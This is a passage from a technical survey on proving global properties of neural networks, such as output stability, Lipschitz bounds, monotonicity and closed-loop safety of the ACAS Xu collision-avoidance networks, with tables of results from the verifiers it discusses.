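| LHC | 0.001 | 0.99 | 2.4 s | 5.4 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.6 | timeout | 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.7 | 6,742 s | 6,355 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.99 | 182 s | 146 s |
| HAR | 0.001 | 0.6 to 0.99 (five values) | 1.4–2.4 s | 6–12 s |
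| HAR | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | violation found, 11 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.7 | out of memory | timeout |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.8 | timeout | timeout |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.9 | timeout | 11 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.5 s | 7.2 s |

TwoSafe proved the asymmetric property in 12 of the 20 settings and the symmetric one in 15. The 2024 tool succeeded only on the Law network. On the other three, it timed out, ran out of memory or reported violations that did not exist.

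The HAR proofs cover the whole box [−1, 1]⁵⁶¹, which no enumeration method could do. But each input ranges over an interval of length 2, so ε = 0.001 is only 0.05% of that range. At ε = 0.01, or 0.5%, TwoSafe needed a threshold of 0.99 to prove the asymmetric property. The violation at a threshold of 0.6 shows that the network lacks the symmetric property at that threshold, and therefore also the asymmetric one.

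The ACAS Xu proofs cover only the flight states of the first standard ACAS Xu property, which make up about one part in 5,000 of the input space by volume. TwoSafe needed 2,838 splits to prove the symmetric property at a threshold of 0.99 and 168,798 at 0.6. The ACAS Xu guarantee may not apply to any inputs, because the tool's check found none in this region that reach the threshold.

### SABRE: splitting on the sign of a difference

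Difference bounds can also be combined with branch and bound. Ordinary branch and bound splits on whether a neuron is active, which gives four cases per neuron when there are two copies of the network. SABRE, which Fukuda and colleagues published in August 2026, splits on the sign of Δz instead, which gives only two. Δy lies between 0 and Δz when Δz ≥ 0, and between Δz and 0 when Δz ≤ 0. Both ranges are tighter than Wang and colleagues' relaxation, which has to cover both signs at once.

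In the running example, three parts are enough to lower the bound from 0.3 to the true value of 0.2. The first split is on Δz₁. Where Δz₁ ≤ 0, the first neuron cannot increase the difference, and the linear program returns 0.2. Where Δz₁ ≥ 0, it still returns 0.3. Splitting this part on Δz₂ gives 0.2 in both resulting parts.

SABRE is incomplete, however, because knowing the sign of a difference does not determine whether the neuron is active. Consider a network with one input between −1 and 1:

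s(x) = ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(−x − 0.5)

This function is flat between −0.5 and 0.5 and has a slope of 1 on either side, so two inputs that are 0.1 apart have outputs at most 0.1 apart. If x is larger than x′ by 0.1, SABRE's bounds allow the first neuron to rise by 0.1 and the second to fall by 0.1, so the output could change by 0.2. Both cannot happen in the real network, because the first neuron is active only above 0.5 and the second only below −0.5. Since both signs are already fixed, SABRE has nothing left to split on and cannot prove a tighter bound, such as 0.15. Splitting on the neurons' states would prove it.

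SABRE first runs RaVeN, a 2024 verifier by Banerjee, Xu and Singh that computes difference bounds without splitting. RaVeN also uses information about each copy. For example, if a neuron is inactive in both copies, its output difference is 0 whatever Δz is. If RaVeN fails, SABRE estimates which split would improve the output bound most and begins there. With this estimate, SABRE solved 67 additional ACAS Xu problems, compared with 44 when splits were chosen at random.

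Fukuda and colleagues tested both tools on 817 output-stability problems. The time limit was 7 minutes for ACAS Xu, 10 minutes for MNIST, and between 30 minutes and two hours for CIFAR-10 and the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, depending on ε.

| Benchmark | Neurons | ε | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 0.1 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 47% |
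| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 1/256 to 3/256 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 54% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 1/256 to 3/256 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 32% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 1/256 to 3/256 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 21% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 6,287 | 1/256 to 3/256 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 36% |

Together the tools solved 319 problems, or 39%. RaVeN alone solved 14%.

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems cover only part of the input domain, because both inputs have to lie within 2/256 to 12/256 of a given image in every pixel. The two inputs can move independently, so this is more than local robustness, but the largest of these boxes for MNIST covers less than one part in 10⁸⁰⁰ of all possible images by volume. We therefore can't infer from the percentages how SABRE would perform on the whole domain.

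Splitting on differences isn't always better than splitting on individual neurons. On ACAS Xu, SABRE solved 67 problems that RaVeN could not, while two versions that split on neuron states solved 9 and 12. On CIFAR-10, SABRE solved 23 and the other versions solved 28 and 31, but the result depended on the size of the perturbation. With ε = 1/256, SABRE solved 5 and the other versions solved 16 each. With ε = 3/256, SABRE solved 8 and they solved 4 each. When the inputs are very close, the difference bounds are already narrow, so splitting them gains little. Fukuda and colleagues also found more unstable neurons in the CIFAR-10 network, and SABRE does not split on those directly. They suggest combining both kinds of split, but have not yet determined when to use each.

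### How the methods compare

The table lists the largest network in each set of experiments, though the tool may not have succeeded on every query for that network.

| Method | What it proves | Largest network | Input change | Can it always settle the question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | limit on the output change | over 5,000 neurons | 0.1 in the worked example | no |
| VHAGaR | interval for the smallest safe margin | 2,077 neurons | up to 0.1 per pixel, or a visible change such as a black square | yes, given enough time |
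| 2024 softmax verifier | same class above a confidence threshold | up to 50 neurons | 0.001 to 1 | no, because of the softmax approximation |
| TwoSafe | same class above a confidence threshold | 500 ReLUs | 0.001 to 0.1 | no |
| SABRE | limit on the output change | 9,518 neurons, near given images only | 0.1 for ACAS Xu, up to 3/256 for images | no |

We can't rank the methods from these figures, because the researchers tested them on different problems. TwoSafe and SABRE both used ACAS Xu, but SABRE allowed input changes 100 times as large and proved a different property. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen could not compare VHAGaR with Wang and colleagues' method because that method's code was not available.

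The number of neurons is also a poor measure of difficulty. A change of 0.1 per pixel is 10% of a pixel's range. Relative to the input range, that is 200 times the change in TwoSafe's fastest HAR proofs. VHAGaR takes up to three hours on such a problem and may return a margin that no real image reaches. TwoSafe finishes those proofs in seconds, but they cover changes that may be smaller than sensor noise.

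The way a network was trained can matter as much as the choice of tool. TwoSafe verified the HAR network at ε = 0.001 without splitting, while ACAS Xu, which has fewer neurons and far fewer inputs, needed thousands of splits. ACAS Xu has six hidden layers in which errors can build up. The HAR network was trained with L1 regularisation, which penalises large weights and pushes many towards 0. Athavale and colleagues note that this also helps with other verification problems.

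## Can a network be built so that global properties are easy to prove?

The tools in the previous section work on networks that are already trained, and they often run out of time. A designer who knows in advance what has to be proved can choose a network that makes the proof short. One option is to limit how fast the network's output can change as its input changes, using a bound that takes only a few matrix calculations to compute. Another is to restrict the architecture so that the property holds for every possible setting of the weights. A designer can also train an ordinary network to have fewer unstable neurons or linear regions, which leaves less work for a general verifier.

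### A Lipschitz bound from the layers

Computing a ReLU network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, but an upper bound is easy to compute. If one layer enlarges a change in its input by at most a factor of 2, and the next by at most a factor of 3, the two together enlarge it by at most a factor of 6. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so its factor is 1. The product of the weight matrices' factors, known as their norms, is therefore an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

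If distance is measured as the largest change in any coordinate, the norm of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. In the running example, the first layer has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the output layer has the single row (1, 1), so each layer has norm 2. The product of the norms is 4, but the network's true Lipschitz constant is 2.

The product is too high because it assumes that both layers amplify the same change by their maximum factor. The first layer doubles the change (0.1, 0.1) by turning it into (0.2, 0). The output layer doubles a change only if both neurons change equally, and here the second neuron doesn't change.

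Such mismatches multiply with depth. For a block that applies the example's first matrix, a ReLU, the same matrix again and another ReLU, the norms give a bound of 4, but the true constant is 2. For ten of these blocks in a row, the bound is 4¹⁰, about a million, while the true constant is 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

With Euclidean distance, the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it lengthens any vector. Both layers of the running example have norm √2, and the product of the norms, 2, equals the true Euclidean constant. They match because the first matrix lengthens every vector by √2, including the one it maps to the change that the output layer lengthens most.

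Ordinary training does not produce matrices like this. Leino and colleagues calculated a bound of around 10⁷ for a standard classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, far too large to certify anything useful. Semidefinite programming, an optimisation method that can account for interactions between layers, gives tighter bounds but becomes slow for large networks. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) split the problem into smaller constraints for each layer so that they could use the method during training.

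### Training against the bound

Leino and colleagues kept the simple product and changed the training. Their networks have the extra output ⊥ described earlier, whose score is the strongest competitor's score plus an allowance proportional to the Lipschitz bound. Training recalculates the bound as the weights change. Since ⊥ is never the correct label, the usual training loss penalises the network whenever the top score does not exceed ⊥'s score.

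The network can avoid the penalty by widening the gap between its scores or by reducing the bound. Multiplying the output weights by 10 doesn't help, because that multiplies both the gap and the allowance by 10.

Training this way lowered the CIFAR-10 bound to 15.8. A search for steep places in the network found a slope of 11.0, so the bound is at most 1.44 times the true constant. For Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the bound was 12.5 and the steepest slope found was 5.9. Leino and colleagues estimate that tightening the CIFAR-10 bound from 15.8 to 11.0 would raise the share of images with a correct and certified label from 58% to 64%.

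### Layers that preserve length

Most later work builds the network from layers that each have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the product is also at most 1. The bound is tightest if the weight matrices are orthogonal, meaning that they preserve the length of every vector. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe three ways to obtain such matrices:

- **A penalty** in the training loss pulls the weights towards orthogonal matrices. They usually end up only close to orthogonal, so the constant isn't guaranteed.
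- **A formula** turns unrestricted numbers into an orthogonal matrix. In two dimensions, for example, the program can learn an angle and use the matrix that rotates by this angle. Every angle gives a valid layer.
- **A modified optimiser** starts with orthogonal matrices and moves only along the set of such matrices.

ReLU is a poor match for these layers because it erases all changes in inactive neurons, so the network's real slope falls below the bound. Designers often replace it with a function that sorts values in small groups, or with the absolute value. Within a linear region, these functions only reorder values or flip their signs, which preserves the length of a change. Attention layers are harder to include, since standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant on an unbounded input space. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional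 networks.

### What certified accuracy measures

For a network with Lipschitz constant L, measured in Euclidean distance, the label of an input cannot change within the radius

(top score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

The √2 allows for one score falling while the other rises. With L = 1 and a radius of 36/255, every input in the domain with a gap between the scores above 0.2 keeps its label within that radius, whether it is a photograph or noise. This guarantee, proved without any search, is the margin-based definition of global robustness from earlier, with δ = 0.2.

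Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one required. This shows how often the global guarantee is useful on photographs, but not what share of the input domain it covers.

Other methods report the same kind of percentage without any useful global bound. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021) describes a bound computed separately around each input. This local bound is provably tighter than the global one, but each certificate applies only to inputs near one image.

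The table compares LipNeXt, the 1-Lipschitz network of Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), with BRONet, a network from 2025. Both sets of results are from the *LipNeXt* paper. LipNeXt uses the modified optimiser and has up to two billion parameters. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | Euclidean radius | Certified accuracy |
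|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 87.2% | 36/255 | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 36/255 | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 108/255 | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 63.6% | 36/255 | 55.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 45.5% | 36/255 | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 52.3% | 36/255 | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 36/255 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, trained for a larger radius | 41.0% | 1 | 22.4% |

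Progress has been fast on CIFAR-10, where Leino and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 58.4% at radius 36/255 in 2021. But networks with a Lipschitz constraint still have lower ordinary accuracy than networks without one. Good unconstrained networks correctly label well over 95% of CIFAR-10 images and over 80% of ImageNet images.

The certified changes are also small. A Euclidean radius of 36/255 allows one colour value to change by 36 of its 255 levels, or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image to change by about 0.65 levels each. VHAGaR's limit of 0.1 per pixel on a digit image allows a Euclidean change of up to 2.8, about 20 times as large. But VHAGaR's typical guarantee for that change covered no images in the dataset, whereas LipNeXt's covers most of them.

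### Whether the computed bound is correct

A certificate is sound only if L is at least the true Lipschitz constant. Programs often estimate the Euclidean norm of a matrix by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the matrix and its transpose, then measures how much the matrix lengthens the result. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so stopping early makes it too small. Running more iterations does not always fix this. If a matrix stretches one axis by 3 and the other by 1, a vector that starts exactly on the second axis stays there, and the estimate remains 1 instead of 3.

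Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, also found errors in Leino and colleagues' published code. They took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which hardly changes what the network computes. The code then certified 98.42% of the test images as correct and robust at radius 1.58. For 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, Tobler and colleagues found a change within this radius that altered a label that the code had certified.

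Their replacement uses Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly multiplies a matrix by its transpose, takes the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and takes further roots to undo the growth caused by the multiplications. For the first matrix of the running example, the successive bounds are 2, 1.68, 1.54 and 1.48, and the true norm is 1.41. Tobler and colleagues verified their program with Dafny, a language that checks proofs about code.

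The program proved useful bounds for ordinary ReLU networks trained with Leino and colleagues' method. For a clothing classifier with 12 hidden layers and 1,664 neurons, computing the bounds took 20 minutes. Certifying each new output then took about 8 milliseconds, regardless of the network's size. The classifier had an accuracy of 89.1% and a certified accuracy of 79.54% at radius 0.25. A CIFAR-10 network of similar size had an accuracy of only 57.7% and a certified accuracy of 35.95% at radius 0.141, so this simple architecture doesn't seem to be enough for colour photographs.

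The proof still assumes exact arithmetic, which real hardware does not perform. This gap is wider for LipNeXt, because Hu and colleagues trained it in a low-precision number format. Brau and colleagues warn that whether its Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic used throughout training.

### Does a global bound force a loss of accuracy?

A network that is not allowed to be steep anywhere can still draw complicated boundaries between classes. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) shows that we can make any network 1-Lipschitz, without changing any decision, by dividing all its scores by its Lipschitz constant. In the running example, we would halve the output and lower the threshold for "high" from 1 to 0.5. This also halves the margins, so it does not improve robustness, but it shows that the constraint alone does not reduce accuracy.

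Béthune and colleagues also show that a 1-Lipschitz function can have almost any decision boundary. The distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, is 1-Lipschitz and gives every input the largest certificate possible. To test this, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, and it learned 99.96% of them.

A second version of the objection is that the steepest place in the domain determines the global bound, which can then be too loose to certify robust points elsewhere. Leino and colleagues prove that this is avoidable in principle. If a classifier is robust within ε at each of finitely many points, any two of these points with different labels are more than 2ε apart. A boundary halfway between them is then more than ε from both, and a function that rises steadily with distance from this boundary certifies every point with one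 global bound. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a function, or that it will work well on new images.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, argue that the real obstacle is a lack of training data. In their proof, each input has many coordinates equal to 1 or −1 and one tiny coordinate whose sign gives the label. The large coordinates also determine the label, but through an arbitrary rule. An ordinary classifier can use the tiny coordinate and always be right. A robust classifier has to learn the rule instead, because a tiny change to the input can erase the tiny coordinate. When there are at least 64 times as many combinations of large coordinates as training examples, no learning method achieves robust accuracy much better than guessing, even though a perfect robust classifier exists.

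More data does help with photographs, although they are a less extreme case. When Hu and colleagues added computer-generated images to the CIFAR-10 training set, the accuracy of a LipNeXt with 256 million parameters rose from 85.0% to 88.2%, and its certified accuracy at radius 36/255 rose from 73.2% to 79.2%. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's finding that doubling the training set raised certified accuracy by about five percentage points.

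These replies refute the claim that a global bound makes high accuracy impossible for classifiers, but engineers currently still lose accuracy. The loss grows when they train for more robustness. In the last two rows of the table, training for radius 1 instead of 36/255 lowered LipNeXt's ordinary accuracy on ImageNet from 57% to 41%. *LipSSD* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a network that locates objects in images. The constrained version was competitive with the original on two datasets but less accurate on a third, and took about twice as long to train.

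The objection is correct for networks whose output is a physical quantity. If a controller's output has to rise by 10 while its input rises by 1, the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 10. We can't rescale the output, because its size has a physical meaning.

### Monotone networks

A network can also have a property because of its architecture, whatever weights it learns. For example, to ensure that the output never falls when x₁ rises, it is enough to forbid negative first-layer weights on x₁ and negative weights in all later layers. A rise in x₁ then never lowers any value in the first layer, so it never lowers any value in the next layer, and so on to the output. The running example satisfies this rule, so we can prove that it is monotone in x₁ without any search. The first-layer weights on x₂ can still have either sign.

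The rule also excludes many monotone functions. A ReLU network with no negative weights after the first layer is convex, so its slope never decreases along a straight line. It can't compute min(x, 1), which rises and then levels off, because that requires subtracting a ReLU, as in x − ReLU(x − 1). One remedy is to add neurons that compute min(0, z), which is also monotone. The network can then compute min(x, 1) as 1 + min(0, x − 1).

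Another construction needs no sign constraints. If the slope of a network h in x₁ always lies between −K and K, then h(x) + K·x₁ has a slope in x₁ between 0 and 2K, so it is monotone in x₁. In the running example, adding x₂ to the output changes the slopes in x₂ from 0, 1, −1 and 0 to 1, 2, 0 and 1. The sum can level off or bend in either direction within that range of slopes. The designer needs a proven value for K and can compute one from the layer norms. If this bound is loose, the slopes the network can reach cover only part of the range from 0 to 2K.

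### The Sliding Door Network

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Global Robustness Verification Networks*, designed the Sliding Door Network to have fewer activation patterns, so that a program can trace each class back to the inputs that produce it. Each layer divides its neurons into groups. The network takes the first group whose weighted inputs are all positive (the "active door") and multiplies its values by a constant, 2 in the experiments. It sets the values of the first group whose weighted inputs are all negative (the "inactive door") to 0. All other groups pass through unchanged.

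A layer with m groups has only m² + m + 1 patterns, because a pattern consists of just the positions of the two doors, either of which may be missing. A network with one layer of 16 groups of four neurons and a second layer of 12 groups of two therefore has 273 · 157 = 42,861 patterns. A ReLU network with the same 88 neurons has up to 2⁸⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁶.

The program starts tracing at the output, with the inequalities that must hold for one class to win. For each pattern, it replaces every neuron's value with its formula in terms of the previous layer and adds the inequalities that define the doors. When it reaches the input, it has a list of linear inequalities for each pattern.

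On MNIST digits, four Sliding Door Networks reached accuracies between 95.08% and 95.45%. ReLU networks of the same sizes reached 97.80% to 98.28%. The Sliding Door Networks made more than twice as many errors, although the difference in accuracy was less than three percentage points.

The design has two further disadvantages. First, the output can jump. If the active door's weighted inputs are 0.01 and 5, the layer returns 0.02 and 10. If the first value drops to −0.01, the group is no longer a door and the layer returns −0.01 and 5. A network with such jumps generally has no finite Lipschitz constant. Second, the inputs that share a pattern need not form a polytope, because every group before the active door must contain at least one value that is not positive, and any value in the group can fill that role. There can therefore be many more convex pieces than patterns.

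Sun and colleagues' robustness check looks for small isolated regions and narrow protrusions of a class. It uses random samples to find neighbouring regions and estimate their sizes, so it can miss some and doesn't provide a proof either. They demonstrated it on digit images reduced to 4 × 4 pixels and on a problem with two inputs.

### Training for fewer unstable neurons or regions

Designers can also keep the ReLU architecture and train the network to be easier for a general verifier to check. One method penalises unstable neurons. For each training example, the program computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each neuron's weighted input over a small neighbourhood of the example. If l is negative and u is positive, it adds a penalty such as −l·u to the loss. Around the point (0.8, 0.1) with radius 0.4, the weighted input of the second neuron in the running example ranges from −0.1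 to 1.5, so the penalty is 0.15. Training can remove this penalty by moving the neuron's boundary away from the example or by shrinking its weights, which a general penalty on absolute weights also encourages.

This method is better suited to local proofs than to global ones. A neuron that is stable on the whole input domain is either always inactive and contributes nothing, or always active and adds only an affine function, so a network made entirely of such neurons is affine. For a global proof, reducing the number of linear regions is more useful. By the bound given earlier, halving a wide layer with five inputs cuts the maximum number of regions about 32-fold.

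Fewer regions make curved functions harder to approximate. If we replace x² between 0 and 1 with k straight pieces of equal width that meet the curve at their ends, the largest error is 1/(4k²). Halving the number of pieces quadruples the error.

Leino and colleagues mention earlier training methods that enlarge a network's linear regions. If training enlarges only the regions around the training examples, the rest of the domain can still contain many small regions, and a global proof has to cover those too.

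The ReluSplitter benchmark provides good evidence that instability slows verifiers, but there is less evidence that training can speed up global proofs. TwoSafe verified the activity-recognition network much faster than ACAS Xu, but the two networks differ in more than the penalty on large weights, so the comparison does not show how the penalty itself affects verification speed or accuracy. Measuring both effects would require training the same architecture with and without the penalty and running the same global query on each version.

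## Which trained networks have been verified over a whole operating range?

Only a few trained networks have a proof that covers their whole operating range. Most are small controllers with two to six inputs. The others include toy transformers and small networks that make decisions about people. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks are the most studied, but the only standard ACAS Xu property that covers the full input domain is false.

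### Why ACAS Xu suits verification

ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft how to avoid another aircraft. Its designers computed the best advice offline and stored it in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory in certified avionics. As Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reluplex*, 45 neural networks that take up less than 3 MB in total can replace the table.

Seven quantities determine the advice. Two of them, the previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values), select one of the 45 networks. That network receives the other five: the distance to the intruder, the angle at which it appears, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per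 second and a strong one by 3.

Every input is a physical quantity with a known range. The distance runs from 0 to 60,760 feet, the ownship's speed from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder's from 0 to 1,200, and both angles can take any value. Engineers can therefore state a requirement with a few inequalities, and they can also compare the networks with the original table.

The *Reluplex* paper defines ten properties. The table lists seven of them, with the share of the domain's volume that each covers and the results from 2017.

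| Property | Requirement | Share of the domain | Result in 2017 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 1 in 5,000 | proved for 41 networks, 4 timeouts | 110 hours |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: some turn | 1 in 40 million | proved for 42 networks | 8 hours |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right turn | 1 in 180 million | proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
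| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 in 2,000 | proved for 1 network | 50 hours |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | all of it | timeout | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 in 900 | violated | 11 hours |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 in 29,000 | proved for 1 network | 6 hours |

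The properties sound broader in words than their inequalities are. Property 6 restricts the intruder's heading to within 0.3 degrees of the direction opposite to the ownship's, although its description suggests that it covers every distant intruder. Without this restriction, it would cover 62% of the domain. Property 4 fixes the relative heading at 0, so it covers a slice with no volume.

### From hours to seconds

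Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programs, to networks with ReLUs. It uses separate variables for each neuron's weighted input z and output y, and temporarily allows values that violate y = max(0, z). The search starts from values that break some of the requirements and repairs one violation at a time.

The paper's example has one input x and computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The task is to find an x between 0 and 1 for which the output is at least 0.5:

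1. Set all variables to 0. The output is now too small.
2. Raise the output to 0.5. Since the output is y₁ + y₂, raise y₁ to 0.5 as well.
3. The first neuron now has z₁ = 0 and y₁ = 0.5, which no ReLU allows. Raise z₁ to 0.5.
4. Because z₁ = x and z₂ = −x, this makes x = 0.5 and z₂ = −0.5. The second neuron's output of 0 is still correct, so x = 0.5 is a solution.

Reluplex splits on whether a neuron is active only after repairing that neuron five times. On property 8 it never nested more than 69 splits, although the network has 300 ReLUs. The program used floating-point arithmetic and checked the rounding error, but these checks do not guarantee soundness.

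Solving times have since fallen by a factor of several thousand. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues gave each tool 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu queries. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and a new tool called Vibecheck solved all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. PyRAT proved property 1 in one to three seconds per network, while Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours for each network it finished. Part of the difference comes from faster machines.

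Vibecheck, which developers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, came second overall in the competition. The competition also included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that looks for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits a problem into smaller ones. SuperSimple settled 92 of the 186 queries, so about half of them no longer test what a modern verifier can do.

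Most of the 47 counterexamples do not reveal dangerous behaviour:

- **Property 2** accounts for 39. It forbids "clear of conflict" from getting the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The 2017 researchers decided that violations were acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory.
- **Properties 3 and 4** account for six. They fail on the three networks that the 2017 study left out, which handle cases where the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for about a minute or more. A turn is not urgent there.
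- **Properties 7 and 8** account for one each. The counterexample to property 8 is an input on which the network disagrees with the original table.

The three best tools now find a violation of property 7 in under two minutes, while path enumeration took more than an hour and a half in 2020. The 2026 competition also tested whether ACAS Xu networks are monotone, using 50 queries on 31 networks, and all 50 had counterexamples.

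### Why correct advice does not make a flight safe

All these properties restrict the network's advice at a single moment. During a flight, the network gives advice repeatedly, and each piece of advice changes the situation in which it gives the next one. Engineers call this a closed loop.

Property 3 shows how little a requirement on a single moment can guarantee. It applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. If they are at the same altitude, they meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn changes the ownship's heading by less than 3 degrees in that time, so the advice comes too late to prevent the collision.

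The property also doesn't require consistent advice. A network that alternated between advising strong left and strong right turns every second would satisfy it, but the aircraft would keep flying almost straight ahead. A proof that a flight is safe has to include the aircraft's motion.

### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the closed loop over all distances, angles and speeds in the operating range. They favoured the system by assuming that the sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every advisory immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. A system that fails under these conditions cannot be safe in every real flight.

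Their method starts from the collisions and works backwards:

1. Collect all the states in which the aircraft have lost vertical separation and are less than 500 feet apart horizontally. Divide these states into cells according to position, heading, speeds, previous advisory and whether the altitude difference was changing.
2. For each cell, compute where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. With a fixed turn rate, the motion is linear in the positions and velocities, so a polytope describes the answer exactly.
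3. Round these earlier states to a grid and run the network on each grid point. Keep only the states in which the network gives the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no states are left or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is where an encounter begins.

If no states are left for any cell, no encounter can end in a collision. If the search reaches the start of an encounter, it has found a possible collision course. The method only has to run the network, so it works for any architecture. But the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which limits the method to systems with few inputs.

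Step 3 replaces the real system with one that rounds its inputs, so a proof applies only to the rounded system. Bak and Tran therefore replay every collision course on the original networks. If the original networks avoid the collision, Bak and Tran refine the grid and try again.

The first attempt used a grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which gives 1,267,200 cells. It found collision courses within a minute, and the original networks also led to collisions on them. In one case, the ownship was already moving out of the path of a fast intruder approaching from behind, but the networks advised a turn that brought it back into that path.

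Another collision happened 159 seconds into the flight. A few seconds before impact, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

Random testing would have missed the more surprising failures. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters at a constant altitude difference and another 150 million in which the aircraft were losing vertical separation. There were about 1,700 collisions in the first set and about 7 in the second. The ownship flew no faster than 343 feet per second in the second set's collisions, but the backward search found a collision in which it flew at 964 feet per second.

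The search also proved that the rounded system never collides when ownship speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, which is 18% of the speed range. The proof took 32 minutes and involved 3.7 million cases. The proof checks for collisions only once per second, so a full proof would also have to cover the time in between.

An engineer could make this proof apply to a real system by adding the rounding step to its software. The system would then behave like the large lookup table that the networks were meant to replace, without having to store one. These results concern an early prototype of the compressed networks and do not show whether other versions of ACAS Xu are safe.

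### Combining a network proof with a proof about physics

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) handles the physics and the network separately. It starts with a control envelope, a rule that permits several actions in each state. A proof in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine programs with differential equations, shows that a system will never have an accident if it always takes a permitted action. The verifier then only has to show that the network always outputs a permitted action.

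Suppose, for example, that a car is p metres behind another and approaching it at v metres per second, and that braking reduces this speed by 5 metres per second every second. The car can stop in time if p is greater than v²/10, which is 10 metres at v = 10. If the controller chooses an action once per second, the envelope always permits braking, but it permits coasting only if the gap will still be long enough one second later. At v = 10, coasting for one second uses up 10 metres, so the gap must be more than 20 metres, and a network that coasts with a gap of 15 metres violates the envelope.

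The network needs to obey the envelope only in states from which the car can still stop. These states form an invariant: a permitted action never leads out of them, so a proof about a single decision covers a journey of any length. Most other closed-loop tools can cover only a fixed number of seconds.

The condition p > v²/10 is not linear, but ordinary verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues built a tool that replaces each curve with straight pieces and passes the linear problem to a verifier based on path enumeration. If the verifier finds a counterexample, it returns the whole linear region around that counterexample. The network is affine on that region, so a solver for polynomial inequalities can check the original condition exactly without considering the network's neurons, which makes the method complete.

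The networks checked give vertical advice, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". Each previous advisory has its own network, with 270 ReLUs in six layers. The check covered all inputs for an intruder in level flight, with height differences of up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second for the aircraft receiving the advice, and between 6 and 40 seconds until the aircraft meet. It ignored "clear of conflict" advisories.

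| Previous advisory | Result | Time | Regions with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 hours | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 hours | – |
| Descend, 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 hours | 49,428 |
| Climb, 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 hours | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent, 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 hours | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb, 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 hours | 11,323 |
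| Strengthen descent, 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 hours | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb, 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 hours | 7,846 |

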